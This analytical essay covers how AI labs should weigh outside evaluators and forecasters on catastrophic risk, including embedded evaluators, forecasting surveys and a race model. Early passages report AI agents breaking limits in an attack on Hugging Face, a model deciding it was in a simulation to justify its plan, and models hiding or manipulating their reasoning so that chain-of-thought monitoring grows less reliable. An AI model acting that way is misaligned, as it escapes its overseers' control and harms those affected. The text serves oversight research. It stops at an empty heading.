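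He describes two ways of training models to behave well, each with a weakness. The first is to reward good behaviour while a model learns to achieve goals, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never tried to manipulate people, but they broke other limits, which went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second is to have a model absorb good values from its training text, but enough later training on very hard goals can teach it to bend those values to get results.

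Without a theory, labs have to watch what their models do, and OpenAI mainly does this by reading the chain of thought. Pachocki says OpenAI's evaluations show that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more reasoning without writing it down.

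This weakens METR's reassuring finding from the spring. METR thought that monitoring was likely to work because the best models couldn't do long, hard reasoning without writing it out. That may still have been true in September, since Pachocki doesn't say that models could do the hardest tasks silently. But he describes a trend that would eventually make the finding obsolete. METR designed its assessment to be repeated periodically, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026.

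Better access to the evidence has not ended the disagreement. Pachocki says that recent incidents involving another company's model probably showed the second weakness, a model bending its values to reach a goal. He doesn't name the model, but the description fits Mythos 5, which first reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet and then decided it was in a simulation. Anthropic, which has the full records, considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Each interpretation suits the company that offers it, and the two lead to different forecasts. Anthropic can fix a faulty test environment, but a tendency to rationalise could get worse as models reason better.

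Other people with inside knowledge are more pessimistic about the future than about the present. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the METR investigators, had no strong reason to think the AI assisting the investigation would sabotage it, but he expects that to change with later models. His co-investigator Ajeya Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late. Her figure is better read as a sign of alarm than as a measurement, because it is hard to know what would count as halfway.

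Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. But the blogger Zvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. People who speak out or resign aren't a representative sample of lab staff. Still, if internal evidence settled the question of catastrophic risk, people who had seen so much of it should disagree less about the risk's size and form.

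A lab's evidence that a model has a dangerous ability is a better guide to later models than evidence that it lacks one. If a current model can break into a company's systems, later models will very probably be able to as well, since developers rarely make their models less capable. If a current model can't hide its tracks, that is much weaker evidence about later models. METR's findings about agents in early 2026 therefore give a rough minimum for what later models can do, but no maximum. The difference is smaller for evidence about a model's willingness to do harm, because later training could remove a bad habit as well as create one. When a lab uses unpublished tests to argue about future risk, other actors have more reason to rely on the dangerous abilities it found than on its failure to find others.

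## How much weight should developers give to outsiders who cannot build frontier AI?

When judging what future models might do, a developer should give the views of an outsider with good judgment about as much weight as those of a leading lab, and more once the outsider has seen the lab's evidence. It is hard to tell which outsiders have good judgment, partly because people who already fear AI may be the most likely to study its risks. In 2026, the labs still decided how much of their evidence outsiders could see.

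### Who belongs in the vote

Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting a majority vote to capable actors may skew the result. Some organisations could have become capable but never developed the means because they judged the project bad. A vote without them favours those that liked the project from the start.

A variation on the model shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and many organisations estimate that value with a standard deviation of 1. Only the 15.9% whose estimates are positive build the capability. Years later, every organisation makes a second, equally noisy estimate, whose error has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in its first. Of the organisations that built the capability, 39% now favour the step, so a majority vote among five of them would approve it 31% of the time. Five organisations chosen without regard to their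 first estimates would approve it 3.1% of the time.

If four organisations that declined to build vote with the five builders, the chance that the step is approved falls from 31% to 5.5%. When the step is good, with a true value of +1, including them raises the chance of wrongly rejecting it only from 1.2% to 3.1%.

Outsiders can be a skewed sample too. Somebody who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to spend a career on its dangers. Suppose people take up the subject only if they first judge the step to be worth less than −1. If the step is actually worth +1, 58% of them will still oppose it after a second estimate, so a large group of them would usually vote it down. A developer therefore has reason to ask how its advisers came to the subject, and to consult some people who did not choose to work on it, such as general forecasters.

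Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge the step, or to everyone it would affect. In their example, two of three capable actors favour a step that almost all of the millions affected oppose. Letting those people vote might seem morally preferable, but this is an argument about consent, and it would hold even if the public were poor at estimating the step's value, V*. Competence matters more if the aim is to estimate V* accurately. Bostrom and colleagues note that one advantage of polling only capable actors is that they are fairly easy to identify.

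### Are the builders the most optimistic?

Several people who build frontier AI give some of the highest estimates of its risk. If selection worked as simply as it does in the model, they would give the lowest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI ending humanity.

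Superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, have given much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament held between June and October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various catastrophic risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted, 2,778 people, replied in late 2023. Different groups of respondents saw different versions of the question on extinction.

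| Group | Outcome in question | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 89 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | Some of the 80 experts | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% |

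The event in the last row is narrower than the one in the third, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. This suggests that many researchers' estimates are very noisy. The choice of outcome also matters. When Karger and colleagues asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median rose to 2.1% and the AI specialists' to 12%. Amodei's wording is broader still, but that probably doesn't explain all of the roughly twelvefold gap between his 25% and the superforecasters' 2.1%.

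These figures rule out the simple view that builders go ahead because they see less danger than anyone else. They don't refute Bostrom and colleagues' argument about selection, because the value of building also depends on its benefits and on what would happen without it. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may still build if he expects enormous gains. Public statements by a few leaders are weaker evidence than survey answers, since a leader may have political or commercial reasons to sound worried or calm. The surveys, however, predate the AI agents of 2026.

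A developer that decides to listen to outsiders still has to decide which ones, and discussion alone may not resolve their disagreements. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, debate AI risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A plain average of the two final figures is about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%.

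### What good forecasters do better

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2021) explains why some forecasters are more accurate than others. It treats a forecast as a signal about a hidden quantity that determines whether the event happens. Bias and noise mean much the same as in the curse model, but information here means the part of the signal that varies with the hidden quantity. It therefore depends on both a forecaster's evidence and their skill in interpreting it.

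"Bias, Information, Noise: The BIN Model of Forecasting" analyzes four years of tournaments on world events sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams and selecting the best performers all made forecasts more accurate, partly by reducing noise, or random variation in judgment. Noise reduction played a surprisingly consistent role across all three. Good forecasters therefore have better information and also avoid much of the noise in other people's judgments. They could keep this second advantage even when a lab knows more than they do.

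Forecasters could learn from the answers to the tournament questions, usually within months. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on predictions of AI catastrophe, so skill at forecasting world events may only partly carry over.

In the previous section's example, an outsider who was better than the lab at extrapolation earned 57% of the weight, with a total error variance of 3 against the lab's 4. If the lab shares all its evidence, the outsider no longer has any error about the present, so its total falls to 2 and its weight rises to

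(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 67%

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from listening to the outsider at all. A lab acting alone has a 15.9% chance of approving a harmful step worth −2. That chance falls to 6.3% if the lab pools its estimate with that of an outsider who hasn't seen its evidence, and to 4.2% if it also shares the evidence. These reductions assume that the two make independent errors. If they make partly the same mistakes about the future, with a covariance of 1, the chances are 8.9% without shared evidence and 6.5% with it.

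The outsider gets 57% of the weight only because it extrapolates better than the lab. An outsider who hadn't seen the lab's evidence would get less than half the weight if its extrapolation variance were above 3. If half of the lab's own extrapolation variance were random variation between individual staff members, averaging four separate staff forecasts would cut that variance from 4 to 2.5, and the outsider who hadn't seen the lab's evidence would then get 45%. Averaging would not remove optimism that all the staff shared.

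### How one outsider used a lab's evidence

Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic tested this combination of outside judgment and internal evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI's role in AI research. METR, which had seen unpublished material, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument missed one way AI could substantially speed up research.

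The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at whether such a speed-up had begun. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

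Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected this. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the labs had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5.

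METR's staff found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning in the spring but underestimated what was happening inside the company. Outsiders would have done better to give the lab's statements more weight on this question, which was about its present work. That fits the earlier finding that a lab's advantage is greatest on its current systems.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He and METR had drawn on much of the same data, so their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic interpreted the data sensibly, but their estimates are not independent.

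### Why evaluators want to work inside labs

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (covertly pursue aims their developers don't want), argues that testing from outside is becoming less useful as models get better at recognising tests. It concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings (Apollo Research, 2026).

Labs could check their own models for scheming, and Apollo Research concedes that developers have far more context about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly acquire. Apollo still argues for outside review because detecting scheming takes skills that building models does not, and it is not central to a developer's product. An outside group could develop those skills and apply them at several labs, but only if outside review became routine. It could also examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion.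 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessment can complement a lab's internal safety work but not replace it.

Anthropic offered outside evaluators the most access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Staff could talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

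Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator.

Anthropic gave other evaluators less access than it gave METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only the top tier, which METR alone had reached, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, began in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk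 report.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training.

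| Assessor and lab | Size or length | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | Access to one training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
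| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose four good assessors but did not keep that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It notes that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team, and that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral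 either, but the companies disclosed these restrictions in their own announcements.

One dispute concerns access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. HeadTopics' version of the report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, includes her complaint that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Her complaint is plausible, since an assessor who spoke only to OpenAI's incident managers in June could have missed the message board that another team had noticed.

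If partial access removed half of the uncertainty about current models, the outsider in the numerical example would get a weight of 62%, compared with 57% with no access and 67% with full access. But the calculation assumes that the outsider is good at extrapolation. The labs gave access to people who are good at testing models, and they may or may not also be good forecasters. To get the full benefit, evaluators would have to publish enough information for people with proven forecasting records to use.

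### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

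Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, as usual, and was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

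Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

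METR assessed Anthropic in November under a separate agreement. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so a rival lab or a forecaster might have read it differently than METR did. Because they can't see it, they have to trust METR's judgment as well as its information.

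McCandlish's defence appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, since the unilateralist's curse gets worse as more actors become capable. Withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider who can't see the evidence can't tell how much each reason mattered.

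### Size, leaks and dependence

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that a team with an employee's access also gets an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of its time keeping up. He compares this to security audits in which two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach but never see the rest. Still, he would rather have the METR team at Anthropic than not. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

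Krell's objection matters more when the six people find nothing, because that is weak evidence about the records they didn't examine. If they do find a dangerous behaviour, the unread records don't invalidate the finding. They can also hand some of the reading to AI, though the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found AI unreliable for this.

The labs worry most that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for this reason, though it says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. OpenAI's rules include "cool off periods" for assessors.

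Some of these measures would make outsiders less useful. Apollo Research's case for specialists depends on their applying what they learn across several labs, and an evaluator who can work at only one will know less about how its problems compare with those of other labs. Staff may also speak less freely if another employee watches their interviews. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets to protect as well. A developer that saw their private test questions could train its model to pass.

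METR depends less on the labs for money than its critics might expect. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though labs have given it free access to their models. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, but also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI acquisition offer of more than $5 billion, which at least suggests that it values its independence.

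Dependence on access is harder to avoid. The labs choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for their privileged access. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that, in drafting, editing and redacting the report, their judgment calls had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

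Even a moderate bias of this kind could cancel the benefit of access. In the numerical example, seeing the lab's evidence reduces the outsider's error variance from 3 to 2. If access also biased the outsider by 1 unit in the lab's favour, its mean squared error would return to 3 and its weight would fall from 67% to 57%, the same as before it had access. A bias of 1.5 would make it less reliable than the lab. Evaluators would have less reason to soften a harsh report if they could publish it without losing their access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

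## Why might each developer believe it is the best informed?

A lab can examine all of its own internal evidence but only what a rival has published. If it compares the two, it will nearly always conclude that it knows more than the rival. The rival can make the same comparison and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Unseen evidence on both sides

Suppose two labs share public evidence with a precision of 1, and each also has independent private evidence with a precision of 1. Each lab's estimate then has a precision of 2. But each can see only the public evidence behind its rival's estimate, so it assumes that estimate has a precision of 1. Each lab therefore believes it is better informed than the other, although they are equally well informed. Their combined evidence has a precision of 3, more than either has alone.

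A lab would see the same comparison whether its rival's private evidence had a precision of 0 or 10, so the lab can't use the comparison to tell which of them is better informed.

It can also make a lab misread a disagreement. Suppose a step is worth 0 according to the public evidence, +2 according to the first lab's private evidence, and −4 according to the second lab's. The first lab averages the evidence it has and estimates +1, while the second estimates −2. Pooling all three pieces of evidence gives −0.67, so nobody should take the step. But if the first lab assumes that its rival has only the public evidence, it will attribute the rival's lower estimate to poor judgment rather than different information, and go ahead.

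A rational lab with unpublished evidence would expect a similar rival to have some too. It could also learn about that evidence from what the rival does. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who partly or wholly fail to do this. In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ (chi) measures this failure, from 0 for a fully rational player to 1 for a player who sees no connection between others' actions and their information.

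Their example is a used car on sale for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or good, and only the seller knows which. A good car is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller will therefore accept $1,000 only if the car is worthless, so a rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer thinks a car on offer has a χ/2 chance of being good, and so values it at $1,500 × χ on average. If χ is above two thirds, that value exceeds $1,000 and the buyer buys a worthless car.

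The same reasoning applies to the late entrant that sees a favourable sign after a better-informed lab has held back. A rational entrant puts the chance that the step is good at 14%, while one that completely ignores the lab's restraint stays at 60%. Between these extremes, the estimate rises linearly with χ and passes 50% when χ is about 0.78.

When Eyster and Rabin tested the model on data from several experiments, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than full rationality, except in one condition of one experiment. This is good evidence that people miss some of what others' actions reveal, but it doesn't establish that most people are cursed enough to buy the car.

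A cursed player knows that others have private information but doesn't fully account for how it affects their actions. A lab that assumes its rival knows only what the rival has published makes a cruder mistake, but the lab and the cursed player both rely too heavily on their own evidence. In *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos model cursed traders, who put more weight on their private signals than rational traders do.

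A lab can also misread a rival's silence. Eyster and Rabin describe an election in which candidates can reveal or conceal their pasts. Fully rational voters assume the worst about candidates who stay silent, but cursed voters may not. AI labs have commercial reasons to hide good results as well as bad ones, so a rival's silence about its safety tests needn't mean that the tests went badly or that it ran none.

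### How people treat advice and rank themselves

Psychologists have found that people give too little weight to other people's estimates. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not an adviser's reasons for a different one. They also found that advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain. One well-publicised failure could therefore lead other labs to dismiss a rival's later estimates, even sound ones.

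Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's answer to each question and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average, they moved 27% of the way towards the advice, although their advisers were slightly more accurate. To be as accurate as possible, they would have needed to move 44% of the way on average. In many later experiments of this kind, people moved about 39% of the way on average, and 48% when they had reason to think the advice was good.

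The students who knew more gave advice a weight of 20%, compared with 33% for those who knew less. In a second study, with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 33% to advice close to their own answer and only 17% to advice far from it. That pattern is worrying for AI because a rival's warning that a promising step would be disastrous is far from the developer's own view.

In the first study, discounting the advice made the students' estimates slightly less accurate. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice, and Yaniv calculates that giving it more weight would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, and labs lose that benefit too when they keep their risk estimates from each other.

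People may not notice that they lack information. Fortune describes an experiment in which 1,261 adults read about a fictional school without enough water. One group read only the arguments for merging it with another school, a second read only the arguments against, and a third read both. Those who read only one side still believed they had enough information to make a good decision.

It is less clear that every lab will rank itself above its rivals. Moore and Healy argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they adjust their estimate of themselves more than their estimate of others when a task goes unexpectedly well or badly. Suppose people expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and that the quiz's difficulty, each person's ability and the error in their sense of how they did all vary equally.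 Someone who feels they scored 8 on an easy quiz should then estimate their own score at 7 and other people's at 6, while someone who feels they scored 2 on a hard quiz should estimate their own at 3 and other people's at 4.

A good deal of earlier research fits this theory. People tend to rank themselves above average at driving but below average at juggling. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average student thought they had only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. By this theory, a lab whose releases had gone better than expected would think it was ahead of its rivals, while a lab that found safety research unexpectedly hard would think its rivals were doing better.

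Excessive certainty is more persistent than the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others. Moore and Healy report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time. A lab could therefore be modest about its rank and still underestimate how noisy its own judgments are, which is the more dangerous mistake for an actor deciding alone.

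### From individuals to organisations

These experiments tested individuals. Research on advice within organisations consists mainly of observational field studies, which make it harder to tell why a decision-maker ignored a warning.

Organisations may do better than individuals. The oil companies described earlier seem to have allowed for what their better-informed neighbours knew. But that evidence is unusual because, as Eyster and Rabin point out, most research that uses bids to estimate what bidders think an item is worth assumes that the bidders avoid the winner's curse.

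Developers may also do worse than the students in Yaniv's study. Yaniv considered whether the students stuck to their first answers out of commitment to them, but thought this unlikely because they answered in private and had nobody to justify themselves to. A lab's managers do have to justify their decisions, and they may lose face by admitting that a rival was right. Consulting more of their own staff wouldn't give them the rival's evidence, since none of the staff has seen it.

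A lab may overrate its own information too, if it counts logs that nobody has examined, like those that recorded the break-ins of 2026.

### What developers have said about themselves

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the leaders of three labs have justified moving fast by claiming to be safer than their rivals. The paper mathematically models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. It cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk launched xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" because he saw OpenAI's and Google's systems as misaligned. Sam Altman has defended OpenAI's step-by-step releases as a way for society to adjust, and has presented democratic, US-led AGI as the only hedge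 against authoritarian alternatives.

In Tan's account, Amodei's argument is about influence, Musk's is about having a better goal, and Altman's is about gradual release and political systems, and none of them claims to have better evidence. Each could be right and still know less than a rival about the risk. Tan interprets all three arguments as claims of superior competence in safety, but this fits Altman poorly, because his comparison with authoritarian alternatives would favour other American labs as much as OpenAI.

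But other people inside the labs have described shortcomings at their own companies. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab, including his own, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, said of OpenAI and his own employer, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, acknowledged that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents.

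These admissions are more convincing than praise would be, because they reflect badly on the speakers' own companies. But they don't necessarily remove the motive to race, since a lab can accept that nobody is ready and still believe it is closer to ready than the others.

### How the belief leads to action

Tan's model shows how a lab that believes this can become more willing to act as the feared harm grows. Two actors are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gains a prize V, while the other gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss D. An actor believes that its own system would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. Its expected payoffs are:

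Deploying first: π_self × V − (1 − π_self) × D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π_rival) × D

If the actor thinks both systems are equally safe, the loss from catastrophe is the same on both lines and drops out of the comparison. The actor deploys once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. If it thinks its own system is safer, deploying first has an additional benefit of D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The threshold then becomes

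V* = (I − D × (π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

The table shows how large the prize must be for an actor to deploy when I is 10 and the actor believes its own system is 90% likely to be safe. The last column shows how large the prize must be for deployment to leave the actor better off than if nobody deployed.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Thinks its rival is equally safe | Thinks its rival is 80% likely to be safe | Prize needed to break even |
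|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 0 | 22.2 |

When D is 100, the actor would deploy a system even for no prize, just to stop its rival from going first. As D grows, the actor needs a larger prize to justify deployment but accepts a smaller one.

If both actors are 90% likely to be safe, but each thinks the other is only 80% likely to be, both will hurry to go first even though the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever does. Hurrying raises that chance, because safety in Tan's model improves with the time spent on research before deployment.

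Tan presents this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but that curse arises when an actor overestimates a step's value. Tan's actor may know that the step is harmful and take it anyway because it expects worse from its rival. The two problems can occur together. If labs make random errors in judging their own advantage in safety, the lab that overrates itself most will have the lowest threshold for acting and tend to go first.

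The result depends heavily on assuming that the rival will deploy if the actor waits. If both would wait, the right comparison is with nobody deploying, and a larger D is then a reason for restraint. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race begins, mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. But some people in power make the same assumption as Tan. Axios quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

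A lab's private information can also count against it, because the lab knows about its own unpublished failures as well as its unpublished safeguards, while its rivals' failures may be hidden. A lab can therefore believe it is the best informed without believing it is the safest, and only the second belief creates a saviour premium.

### When the belief is correct

Sometimes one lab really is safer. If the less safe lab knows this, it is more cautious under Tan's formula. When D is 50, a lab that believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's is 90% likely to be safe will deploy only for a prize of at least 18.8. The safer lab will deploy for 5.6, so it tends to go first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%. It may still deploy too early, since it would need a prize of 16.7 to break even.

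Every lab can be right that it knows the most about its own models. But if five labs each claim to be the best informed about a risk they all share, at least four are wrong, unless there is a tie. A lab's confidence doesn't show that it is the exception, because any of the five would be confident after comparing all its own evidence with only what its rivals have published.

A lab that allowed for evidence it hasn't seen would set a much higher standard for concluding that it is the best informed. Suppose the amounts of private evidence held by five labs are independent draws from the same distribution. A lab with the median amount has only a 6% chance of holding the most. To have an even chance, its amount must be at about the 84th percentile of that distribution.

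It would also need to know what a typical amount is, and few people have seen inside several labs.

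## Can past predictions show whose judgment is better?

Past predictions can identify very poor forecasters, but they can't yet show which lab or outside expert is the best judge of catastrophic AI risk. Detecting a small difference in skill takes hundreds of questions, and most AI predictions with known outcomes are about what AI can do, not the harm it might cause. In the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, accuracy on near-term questions was not linked to higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

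### How to score a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a model an 80% chance of passing a test and another gives it 60%. They score 0.04 and 0.16 if the model passes, and 0.64 and 0.36 if it fails. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

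The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so both overstating and understating confidence make the expected score worse. A rule that used the plain difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect to score 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30, the better score, by reporting 100%.

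Forecasters have good *calibration* if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose 30% of events happen. Somebody who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives half the events a 10% chance and the other half 50%, and events in each half happen at exactly those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.17, because the forecasts separate the likelier events from the rest. A lab could therefore be well calibrated about AI risk without knowing anything that others don't.

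### How many predictions it takes

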